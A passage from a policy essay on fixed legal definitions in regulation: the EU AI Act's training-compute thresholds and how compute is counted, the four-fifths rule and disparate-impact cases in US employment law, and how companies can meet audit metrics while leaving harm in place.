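Kutterer doubted this assumption. She found that smaller models had already shown most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4, which include disinformation, biased output and help with weapons. The clearest new risk was that GPT-4 could find risky workarounds when people connected it to other systems. If systemic risks must be specific to the most advanced models, many familiar harms might not count. Yet the December draft's list of systemic risks includes the spread of false and discriminatory content, which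 much smaller models can also produce.

The mismatch matters less if the category only determines who has to investigate. Providers of models in the category must assess what risks those models actually pose, and lawmakers can reasonably require this assessment before anyone has found a problem. On this view, "model with systemic risk" is a misleading name for a model that needs closer examination. The more serious problem is that providers of models below the compute threshold have no duty to investigate systemic risks unless the models have high-impact capabilities anyway or the Commission designates them. The Commission may not know enough to designate a model until somebody has investigated it.

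### A lower line for general-purpose models

All of this applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines without a number. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify. In its guidelines, the Commission turned this into a compute figure. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

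The Commission chose compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure that most providers can estimate. It acknowledged that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Its consultation had proposed a threshold of 10^22, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its comparison models were academic or non-profit research projects and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

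The final guidelines compare eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest model, with 3.8 billion parameters, took the least compute to train and falls below the threshold. A model with only 600 million parameters is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much data.

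The 10^23 FLOP figure is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can still qualify. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models using that much compute and another 126 that might exceed it. Most of the duties at this level concern documentation and copyright.

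### What counts as training compute

For the 10^23 threshold, providers count only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they count cumulative computation, which in principle includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines give examples of what counts and what doesn't.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
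|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Evaluations and adversarial testing |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters become part of the new one | Training the parent model in distillation |
| Further training by the same provider after release | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers |
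| | Research that only teaches the developers something |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100. Further training also counts, because the Commission treats later versions from the same provider as the same model. If the main run takes 7 × 10^24 FLOP and later training adds 4 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

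The exclusion for distillation is hard to reconcile with the general principle. In distillation, a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a parent model, so the parent's training clearly contributes to what the new model can do. Yet if the parent took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the new model takes 5 × 10^24, including the compute used to generate any private data from the parent, the new model is well below the threshold. The Commission would have to designate it to bring it into the category.

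### Calculating the total

The guidelines offer two ways to estimate training compute. One is based on the model's design. For many language models, the total is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 comes from the way these models learn. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

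For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is below the threshold. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it is

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is almost four times the threshold. These are roughly the sizes of two models in the Llama 3 family, which Meta released in 2024.

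The smaller model would reach 10^25 if trained on about 24 trillion tokens, with no added parameters. The formula is meant for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the full number would overstate the compute used.

The other method is based on hardware. The provider multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they reach. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes a chip that can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over 23 days.

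Providers may estimate training compute with any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. For models near the threshold, this margin can determine whether the estimate falls above or below it. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

### Modified models

Companies often adapt models that others have built. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model and takes on a provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model with 405 billion parameters, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

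If the company doesn't know the original total and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk category and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. In the example, a company without the original total would become a provider after using about a quarter as much training compute as a company that had it.

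The Commission chose a fraction because adding the same amount of training data takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. A fixed number would have led to different treatment of similar modifications. If the original model is in the systemic-risk category, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were likely to reach the one-third compute threshold. It is mainly concerned with whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is a rough guide to that. A company can remove a model's safeguards with far less training, and the one-third rule would not make it a provider.

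### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) barely changed this scheme. It kept the definitions of general-purpose models, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, along with the classification rules, the notification procedure and Annex XIII. The Commission's power to amend the threshold still runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

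The amendment changed who judges the codes of practice that providers can use to show compliance. Previously, the Commission's AI Office and a board of member-state representatives jointly assessed whether a code was adequate. Now the Commission decides, taking "utmost account" of the board's opinion. The new paragraph also omits the Commission's earlier power to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU.

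## The case that fixed definitions limit disputes

The main argument for writing a measure into law is legal certainty, meaning that people can work out in advance how the law applies to them. The EU's compute figure gives AI companies this certainty. Without it, they would have to guess how an unfinished model would compare with their competitors' unfinished models.

A fixed measure also stops each side from choosing the statistic that suits it. For example, *Jones v. City of Boston*, a 2014 ruling by the First Circuit federal appeals court, concerned the Boston police's tests of officers' and cadets' hair for cocaine. In 2003, 6 of 529 black employees and 3 of 1,260 white employees tested positive. The city could accurately say that the two rates differed by only about one percentage point, while the employees who sued could just as accurately say that black employees were about five times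 as likely as white employees to test positive. Under a formula like New York's, both sides would have to report the same figure, which is 0.99 if the auditor compares the shares who passed.

A common formula also lets outsiders recalculate the results from the published counts and, if auditors apply the formula in the same way, compare employers. Compute figures are harder to check because developers often don't publish the inputs. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) report that only one model available in the EU in July 2024 had an officially reported training compute above 10^25 FLOP. They had to rely on estimates for the others, including GPT-4.

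### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but only for a limited purpose. They point out that lawmakers want a metric that is easy to measure, so that companies know whether the law applies to them, and that also tracks risk closely, so that the law's burdens fall on the right models. Because it is hard to get both, they propose matching the duties to the quality of the metric. A crude metric should trigger only duties that cost little and that a regulator can later lift, such as notifying the government and testing the model. More expensive and permanent duties should depend on a better metric, such as the results of capability tests.

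Compute suits the first stage largely because a developer can calculate it before training, whereas a capability test needs a trained model. Companies make this calculation anyway because the runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that, at 2024 rental prices, the computing for a final training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and about $70 million for one of 10^26. Most universities and small firms fall below a threshold at that level. The company that rents out the chips can also confirm how much computing a customer used, without seeing the model's design or data.

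Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer might lower its model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion.

Heim and Koessler don't think compute can show whether a model is safe. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, which tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk. Each of these connections is loose, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. The researcher Sara Hooker had questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler largely accept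 her first point but reply that a crude filter is acceptable if closer examination follows. The EU already does something similar with online platforms, which must assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

This argument depends on companies agreeing on how to count compute, and in 2024 there was no standard method. Heim and Koessler thought the details were not critical because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 30% error equals about ten weeks of growth. Their reasoning is useful for studying the industry but less helpful to a company whose model is close to the threshold.

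They also wanted to count only pre-training, the main training run, because developers repeat later fine-tuning many times and it usually added only about 1% more compute. The Act counts fine-tuning too. The Commission's 2025 guidelines answered many of these questions, but people still interpret them differently. The law firm DLA Piper advises that the original model's compute counts toward a distilled model's total when a company is deciding whether the distilled model is general-purpose. But for that decision the guidelines count only computation that directly updates a model's parameters, which seems to exclude the original's training.

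### The four-fifths rule in court

The federal agencies that published the four-fifths rule in 1978 did not mean it to be decisive. Under the paragraph of their guidelines that sets out the rule, a ratio above 0.8 can still be evidence of adverse impact if the gap is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a ratio below 0.8 may not be evidence of it if the numbers are small. In 1979, the agencies explained that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition", but many people have treated it as one. Raghavan and Kim (2026) write in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that software developers are mistaken to rely on the ratio to ensure compliance with discrimination law.

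When the gap between two groups' pass rates is wide, the ratio of those rates can support a claim of disparate impact that nobody contests. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), 64% of white candidates passed a promotion exam, compared with 37.5% of black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. All parties conceded that there was a disparate impact, but they still took the case to the Supreme Court over what the employer could do about it.

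The four-fifths rule is less helpful when the ratio of pass rates is close to 0.8. Maatman and Karasik (2021) describe a case in which the EEOC challenged a test for newly hired drivers. Men passed 95% of the time and women 76.6%, a ratio of 0.81. The employer relied on the four-fifths rule, but women failed nearly five times as often as men. The judge refused to rule for either side without a trial.

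In the Boston case, the two sides had eight years of test results. Black employees had tested positive in 55 of 4,222 tests and white employees in 30 of 10,835. If "selection" means passing the test, the ratio of the lower group's rate to the higher group's is 0.99. If it means testing positive, for which an officer could lose their job, the ratio is 0.21. The rule doesn't specify which to use. The trial judge accepted the city's argument that the gap was too small to matter and ruled in its favour.

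The First Circuit reversed that part of the decision. It asked how likely such a gap would be if black and white employees had the same chance of testing positive. Most federal courts treat a gap as significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, or about 1.96 standard deviations. The gap in Boston was 7.14 standard deviations.

The court's reasons for rejecting one number in favour of another support the case for legal certainty. The city wanted plaintiffs to prove that a gap was "practically significant", or large enough to matter. The judges found no agreed way to measure that and worried that parties "may find it impossible to predict results". They preferred a test that statisticians already used.

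The 5% level also leaves room for dispute. In Boston, the gap exceeded 1.96 standard deviations in only three of the eight years, so some of the plaintiffs probably needed the court to combine years. With enough data, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. In 1991, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, found no disparate impact in a case where the gap was statistically significant but small. Tobia's *Disparate Statistics* describes the appeals courts as split on whether small impacts count.

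Some courts have continued to rely on the older ratio, the four-fifths rule. Fulcrum (2013), a consultancy, criticised federal courts for using it to find that Akron, Ohio, had discriminated when, in the consultancy's view, more rigorous methods suggested otherwise.

A formula also doesn't determine which part of a hiring process to measure. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a state agency had given a written exam to 48 black and 259 white candidates for permanent supervisory jobs. The pass rate for black candidates was 54%, about 68% of the white rate, and anyone who failed could not be promoted. Before the trial, the state promoted 22.9% of the black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. It argued that these overall results, the "bottom line", were a complete defence.

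The exam disadvantaged black candidates under the four-fifths rule, while the process as a whole disadvantaged white candidates. The Court held, five to four, that the overall result did not excuse the exam. The law protects each person's opportunity to compete, so promoting other black candidates did not help anyone the exam had wrongly excluded. The state could still try to show that the exam measured skills a supervisor needs. The decision gave later courts a clear answer on this point, but that answer came from the judges' reading of the law, and the four-fifths calculation was consistent with either outcome.

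It is hard to tell how much litigation the four-fifths rule has prevented. If an employer calculates a ratio of 0.95 and an agency decides not to investigate, there is no court judgment to record it. The First Circuit thought the rule might be useful in this way, as a guide for agencies and a quick check for employers. It has been much less useful in court, where it has helped most when the disparity was already obvious and has given lawyers another point to dispute in closer cases.

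Even this limited role may shrink. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. New York's formula would stay in force because the city wrote it into its own rules.

### High-risk systems without agreed measures

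For high-risk AI systems, the EU took the opposite approach. The AI Act sets requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and robustness, but leaves the technical detail to standards bodies, which missed their deadlines in 2025. That November, the Commission proposed that the requirements apply only once standards or other support tools were available. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The requirements for stand-alone systems, including many hiring tools, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

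The European Parliament and Council's reasons for postponing the duties support the case for agreed measures. They wrote that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and they wanted standards and guidance in place to reduce the risk that member states would interpret the rules differently. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also describes the postponement as a way to ensure that companies have standards before the duties apply.

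But besides the missing standards, the same regulation cites member states' delays in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules and the arrangements for assessing products. Finished standards would not have solved that problem. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical, and neither it nor the lawmakers estimated how much each cause contributed. There was also political pressure to reduce regulation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time. If that is right, better measures would not have removed the main difficulty.

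The rules for general-purpose models, by comparison, took effect on schedule in August 2025 without a harmonised standard. Providers could use the compute threshold to determine which duties applied, and the voluntary code of practice, published a few weeks earlier, to learn how to meet them. A law can evidently take effect on time without formal standards if companies have some other guidance. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the Commission supervises these models itself and did not have to wait for national authorities.

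The lack of standards was probably a major cause of the delay, since the Commission originally wanted to tie the start date to them. Putting numbers in the Act might not have avoided the problem. High-risk systems range from hiring software to components of medical devices, and no single figure could show that a person can properly oversee each of them. New York had to define only one calculation for one type of product, and it still took 17 months from passing the law to issuing the final rule.

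### When the number answers the wrong question

The main objection to fixed definitions is that people can agree on a number and still disagree about what matters. A provider and a regulator may both accept that a model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but they can't tell from this whether the model would help someone build a weapon. In Boston, hardly anyone disputed the counts. The plaintiffs complained that the test produced false positives with a type of hair common among black people, and a ratio of test results couldn't settle whether it did.

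Defenders reply that a trigger only opens an inquiry and that the party concerned can rebut the presumption. Similarly, in US discrimination law, once a plaintiff has shown a statistical disparity, the employer can show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less impact. Heim and Koessler likewise approve of the EU's rebuttal procedure. They argue that because compute is such a crude proxy, a provider whose model turns out not to pose systemic risk should be able to stop the extra tests and drop its precautions.

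Rebuttal is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, provided that providers can realistically use it. DLA Piper points out that the criteria are qualitative and leave the Commission a lot of discretion. A provider may have to prove that dangerous properties have not emerged in its model and will not emerge later, which is difficult. The threshold makes it clear who must notify the Commission, but a provider that contests its classification faces much the same uncertainty as it would under an open-ended test.

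The reply is weaker for models below the threshold, where no presumption triggers an inquiry. It hardly applies to New York, because a low impact ratio there doesn't oblige anyone to investigate.

Parties can also spend years disputing whether a trigger has been met, because so much depends on whether the inquiry opens. The Boston plaintiffs sued in July 2005. The appeals court did not rule until May 2014 that their statistics were enough for the first step, and by then the courts had still not decided whether the hair test was justified.

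## The case that fixed definitions freeze the science

Critics of fixed definitions worry that the method required by law will be hard to replace when researchers find a better one. By then, vendors will have built it into their software, consultants will have trained people to use it, employers will have written it into supplier contracts, and expert witnesses will have learned to defend it in court.

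Changing all of this costs money, and the first company to change also takes a legal risk. Suppose a hiring tool passes under the official ratio, but a newer measure shows that it disadvantages women at the cut-off the employer actually uses. If the employer calculates the newer measure, a rejected applicant's lawyer may obtain the result and use it in court. If the tool instead fails under the official ratio but passes under the newer measure, the employer has to persuade an agency or a judge to accept an unfamiliar statistic. Its competitors can wait for the outcome without the expense or the risk. Every employer could therefore have good reason to keep using a method they all consider inferior.

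The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures provide the longest record for testing this argument. The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice adopted them in August 1978. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. They also require an employer to justify a procedure that has an adverse impact by "validating" it, which means showing with evidence that it relates to job performance.

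### Where the 80% figure came from

*Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) traces the rule to an advisory committee on testing that California's fair employment agency set up in the early 1970s. The committee suggested a simple ratio because statistical tests might be too difficult for many of the people who enforced employment rules. The EEOC then put the ratio into the Guidelines without any formal analysis or simulation of how it would behave, so no study supported 0.8 over, say, 0.75.

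The committee's reason made sense when officials worked with pencil and paper. It no longer applies, since any spreadsheet can run a significance test, but the Guidelines still contain the ratio. Bobko and Roth (2004) credit the ratio with "intuitive appeal" and "arithmetic directness" in *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, but they also find many ambiguities in its definition and use.

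### How often the rule is wrong

The ratio doesn't adjust for the number of people compared. If 50 men and 50 women apply and each person has a 50% chance of selection, one sex's selection rate will fall below 80% of the other's about a quarter of the time by chance alone.

An approximation shows why. If two groups of n people have the same selection rate p, the natural logarithm of the ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about

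√(2(1 − p) / (np))

which is 0.2 when n is 50 and p is 0.5. The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.22, only slightly more than one standard deviation from zero, and chance often produces a gap of that size. If the employer has exactly 50 places to fill from the 100 applicants, the probability rises to 32%, because every place that goes to a man is one fewer for a woman.

Small groups can also hide a real disparity. If the men's true selection rate is 50% and the women's is 35%, the true ratio is 0.7. With 50 people in each group, the calculated ratio will still be 0.8 or higher about three times in ten.

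In large groups, the rule can miss a disparity that is almost certainly real. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, which is above the cut-off. Yet the gap is about seven standard deviations, far more than chance would plausibly produce. If the tool had selected women at the men's rate, it would have selected 500 more of them.

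Researchers knew almost from the start that the four-fifths rule could find adverse impact where none exists or miss it where it does. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, published in *Management Science* in 1979, gives a model for calculating the exact probability of each error when an employer has a fixed number of places.

Roth and colleagues later simulated employers that select people in two stages, such as a test followed by an interview. They first drew majority and minority applicants' scores from identical distributions, so every violation of the four-fifths rule was a false alarm. They varied the share of minority applicants and the size of the pool (200, 400 or 2,000 people). With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, and test selection rates of 30% or 10%, the rule gave a false alarm 10% to 35% of the time.

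A pool like that contains only 24 minority applicants. Suppose an employer hires 18 of the other 176. If it hires two of the 24, the ratio is 0.81, and if it hires one, the ratio is 0.41. A single hiring decision makes the difference between passing and an apparently severe disparity. Agencies check for this by recalculating the ratio as if the employer had hired one more minority applicant and one fewer from the majority. The 0.41 then becomes 0.86, which suggests that the original figure means little.

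Roth and colleagues ran a second set of simulations using differences between groups' average scores that earlier research had found in real selection tests. Simulated employers that used a cognitive ability test and then a structured interview violated the rule about 75% of the time. Most of these violations were not false alarms in the earlier sense, because the simulated groups did have different average scores. But the ratio cannot show whether a test is unfair or measures a skill the job requires.

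Roth and colleagues also tried adding a significance test whenever the ratio fell below 0.8, which removed many of the false alarms in the simulations where the groups had identical score distributions. But in the earlier example with true selection rates of 50% and 35%, the ratio alone would detect the disparity about 70% of the time, and a significance test at the usual 5% level only about a third of the time. No statistic can give a reliable answer with 50 people in each group, so part of the rule's poor record comes from small samples, which would affect any replacement too.

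### The dispute over validation

The Guidelines recognise three ways to validate a test. Criterion-related validity means people with higher scores tend to do better at important parts of the job. Content validity means the test contains a representative sample of the work, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct validity means the test measures a characteristic, such as spatial reasoning, that matters for the job.

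An employer has to document its evidence in detail. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" requirements for criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). A study that leaves one out without a good reason is incomplete.

Meanwhile, psychologists changed their views on testing. In the 1970s, many believed that a test could predict performance well at one workplace and badly at another, even for similar jobs, and that each employer therefore needed its own study. From 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of this variation was due to chance in small samples, and that researchers should pool results from many workplaces. Psychologists also came to regard the three kinds of validity as different evidence on a single question, whether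 a test score supports the conclusion an employer draws from it.

In 2011, Michael McDaniel, Sven Kepes and George Banks argued that the Guidelines were outdated and were harming personnel selection. They wrote that the Guidelines had "substantial influence" on the field but were "inaccurate and inconsistent with professional practice". In a published reply, *The Uniform Guidelines and Personnel Selection* (2011), the EEOC's chief psychologist, Tonowski, disagreed about the cause, arguing that both the problem and its solution lay with the psychological profession.

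The wording of the Guidelines gives Tonowski some support. Section 5 provides for agencies to evaluate new ways of showing validity as psychologists come to accept them. Section 7 lets employers rely on studies from elsewhere if they can show, among other things, that the jobs involve substantially the same work. On paper, then, the Guidelines allowed for better methods without an amendment.

Somebody still had to use the newer method and defend it. Under section 3, a procedure with an adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it "in accordance with these guidelines". An employer with an unfamiliar kind of study risked a court finding that the profession did not yet accept it, and could avoid that risk by commissioning a traditional study. Critics of fixed definitions describe the same first-mover problem, and a general clause welcoming new methods doesn't remove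 it.

An industry of advice seems to have grown up around the Guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel reports that employers generally relied on long, technical guides to understand them, including a popular one of 192 pages. Lawyers and expert witnesses also used the wording. In *Junk science, test validity, and the Uniform Guidelines for Personnel Selection Procedures*, Bryant and Siegel accuse the defence in one case of exploiting language in the Guidelines to make spurious statistical arguments. The case concerned an aptitude test that AT&T had developed and Illinois Bell used in hiring. The court nevertheless ruled that the test was invalid and discriminated against Latino applicants.

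It is harder to establish how much innovation the Guidelines prevented. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that such demanding requirements make employers less likely to try "innovative employment practices", a phrase it takes from the law professor Gail Heriot. It offers no data on what employers would otherwise have tried. The argument also concerns the amount of evidence employers must produce, and that burden could be just as heavy if the Guidelines required the most modern validation methods.

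### What kept changing and what did not

Defenders point out that the Guidelines never prohibited other statistics. Practitioners often calculate the ratio and then run a significance test, which most federal courts prefer.

Researchers also continued to develop alternatives to the four-fifths rule after its ratio was fixed in 1978. *Assessing Adverse Impact* (Ercan, 2012) compared the rule with two significance tests and a new statistic. The new statistic addressed the oversensitivity of significance tests in very large samples, a problem that a federal contracting agency had raised in its manual. Computer scientists have since proposed many ways to measure fairness, including the Holistic AI measures that use every possible cut-off.

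The Guidelines influenced what people studied. Psychologists spent decades documenting the faults of a ratio that a committee had chosen for its simplicity, and they tested new measures against it. Software developers also adopted the ratio, though they were not required to. Raghavan and Kim describe the four-fifths rule as one of a family of "statistical parity tests", which compare how often different groups receive a good outcome. They consider it too crude to identify which practices deserve closer examination, because it flags some unnecessarily and misses others that need scrutiny.

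The official requirement changed much less than the research. The agencies kept the 0.8 figure for decades after the first papers on its error rates. Practitioners mostly added significance tests to the ratio instead of replacing it, partly because of the legal risks. An agency that expects the ratio is unlikely to object if an employer also reports a better measure, but an employer that drops the ratio has to explain why.

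New York's experience also suggests that requirements can lag behind research. Commenters had offered DCWP other statistics and a scheme with several cut-offs, but it chose the ratio from 1978. DCWP was writing a new rule for a new industry, so it faced little of the difficulty of replacing an established method. It switched from averages to the median before auditors had built a business around either. The ratio's familiarity and employers' wish for a simple calculation may have been enough to explain the choice.

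An auditor in New York can still calculate better measures and publish them alongside the required ones, so the law doesn't stop researchers from improving the measures. But it gives employers no reason to pay for the improvements.

The written number does not explain all of the delay. Four federal bodies issued the Guidelines together, so a revision required more agreement than a change to one agency's rule. It would also have reopened a political argument about race and hiring, which the agencies might have avoided even if the Guidelines had contained no number. A legal duty to update a number may not prevent delay either, since the EU's compute threshold is subject to such a duty and has not changed so far.

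### The federal retreat

When federal agencies moved against the Guidelines, their main objection was constitutional. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact claims lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). That December, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers programmes receiving federal money. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them.

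The office replied on 9 June 2026 that they were not. It argued that the Guidelines make employers liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, which pushes them to make decisions based on race. In its view, disparate-impact claims should succeed only where the evidence suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It also confirmed that the Guidelines were "still in effect today".

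A Justice Department opinion can change what federal agencies enforce, but it doesn't repeal the law. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves Title VII unamended and that private and state-law claims can continue. An employer might therefore still need to defend a test in court after federal officials have stopped scrutinizing it.

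OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations through an interim rule, but it still requires hiring practices to relate to the job. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the EEOC has said very little about why it plans to rescind its own part of the Guidelines. That plan was still under White House review when Law360 reported on it, so the Guidelines were apparently still in force in early December 2026, though with much weaker federal support.

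Rescission would remove the old method without replacing it with a better one. The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are related to the job, and would let employers justify a practice by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose. Statistics could still help prove intentional discrimination, but employers would have less need to validate their tests by any method. Researchers who want the government to adopt better measures might find that fewer employers have a reason to measure anything.

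## The case that fixed definitions reward compliance with the letter

The public can still learn something from an outdated measure if companies apply it straightforwardly. But a company that knows exactly what the law requires evaluations to measure can satisfy the wording and leave the harm in place, often without lying. It can do this in four ways.

| Route | What the company must control | What would reveal it |
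|---|---|---|
| Fall outside the scope | The facts that decide whether the law applies, such as how much weight recruiters give a score | Records of how recruiters actually decide |
| Choose the data | The people, period or sample that the auditor studies | The same calculation on data the company did not pick |
| Move the metric | How the product behaves at the point where the law measures it | A measurement at a different point, such as the employer's real cut-off |
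| Change the accounting | The record that supplies the figure | Another record of the same thing, kept for a different purpose |

A company can also take any of these steps for good reasons. An employer may give a score little weight because its recruiters don't trust it, and then there is no reason for the law to cover the tool.

Avoiding the law's scope is the hardest route to detect. Suppose an employer in New York states that a score counts no more than the interview, but its recruiters interview only people who score over 80, so the score alone decides who gets an interview. The city could detect this by comparing the scores with the list of people interviewed, but an employer that considers itself outside the law's scope doesn't have to publish either. The provider of a model below the EU's compute threshold also doesn't have to send the Commission a compute estimate.

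### Choosing the data

A tool's impact ratio depends on the people it is tested on. Raghavan and Kim point out that a firm worried about its ratio for one group can add more qualified applicants from that group to the test data. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.7. The firm adds 30 highly qualified women to the data, and the tool advances all of them. That makes 65 of 130 women, or 50%, and raises the ratio to 1.0. The tool hasn't changed, so it will treat real applicants the same way as before.

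Some tools leave even more room for choice. When a recruiter asks a job platform for the ten best matches for a post, there are no applicants to compare them with. The firm could compare them with everyone on the platform, people in the same industry, or people with the right qualifications, and each group would give a different ratio.

New York's rule limits this by requiring an employer's historical data where there is enough of it. Even so, 16% of the 44 audit reports published under the law and collected in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) relied on test data. In some of the audits, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. Such an audit contains no information about how the tool treats real people, although that doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide something.

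*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes a less obvious version called discrimination hacking. A developer trains many models, or tests one model on many samples, and reports the result with the best fairness figures. The name comes from "p-hacking", in which a researcher tries different analyses until a result looks statistically significant. In both cases the reported result is partly luck and tends to disappear on new data.

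In the earlier example with 50 men and 50 women, if the true selection rates are 50% and 35%, a single sample gives a ratio of at least 0.8 about three times in ten. A developer that draws ten separate samples has a 97% chance of finding at least one such ratio (1 − 0.7^10).

Black and colleagues demonstrated the effect with data on mortgage applications in Boston. They trained four types of model, using software meant to reduce the gap between the sexes in favourable predictions. They did this ten times, each time splitting the data at random into training and test sets. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, did worst, with an average gap of 20 percentage points, about twice that of the others. But on one of the ten splits its gap was 6.7 points, while the other three models had gaps of 8.4, 10.9 and 12.8. A developer that reported only that split could present the worst of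 the four models as the fairest.

Changing the location had a similar effect. When Black and colleagues trained and tested the models on applications from one county and then applied them to a more rural area nearby, the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 points to 30.6. The model that looked fairest in the first county was not the fairest in the second area.

These experiments show that a developer could mislead an auditor this way, perhaps without realising it, but not that hiring vendors actually do. Searching among models can also be useful, because models with almost the same accuracy can differ widely in how they treat each group. Black, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the law should require companies to look for the less discriminatory ones. The important test is whether the chosen model's figures hold up on data that wasn't used to choose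 it.

As safeguards, Black, Gillis and Hall suggest that developers report results across many divisions of the data, log every test they run, and register their method in advance. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) similarly proposes calculating fairness under many combinations of design choices, so that readers can see how much the result depends on them.

A regulator could also test the tool on a population that the developer has never seen. This is difficult because the test data must match what the tool scores, such as videos for a tool that scores video interviews or answers for one that scores questionnaires. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a regulator might have to collect a new dataset for each product, which could be too expensive. Cen and Alur would at least let auditors submit their own inputs and observe what the tool returns, because the resulting evidence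 is certain to come from the tool rather than from records the company selected.

*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes developers who add or drop sensitive characteristics until a system looks fair, or who pick whichever fairness metric gives a good result and suppress the rest. New York fixes both the formula and the groups, which leaves little opportunity for either practice in an official audit.

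### Moving the metric

Raghavan and Kim describe how developers of hiring tools often compare selection rates across groups, remove the data that contribute to any large difference, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. This can make a tool fairer, but it can also produce one that is fair only at the point where the developer tests it. For example, an employer can choose a cut-off at which men and women pass at equal rates, even though men hold most of the top places.

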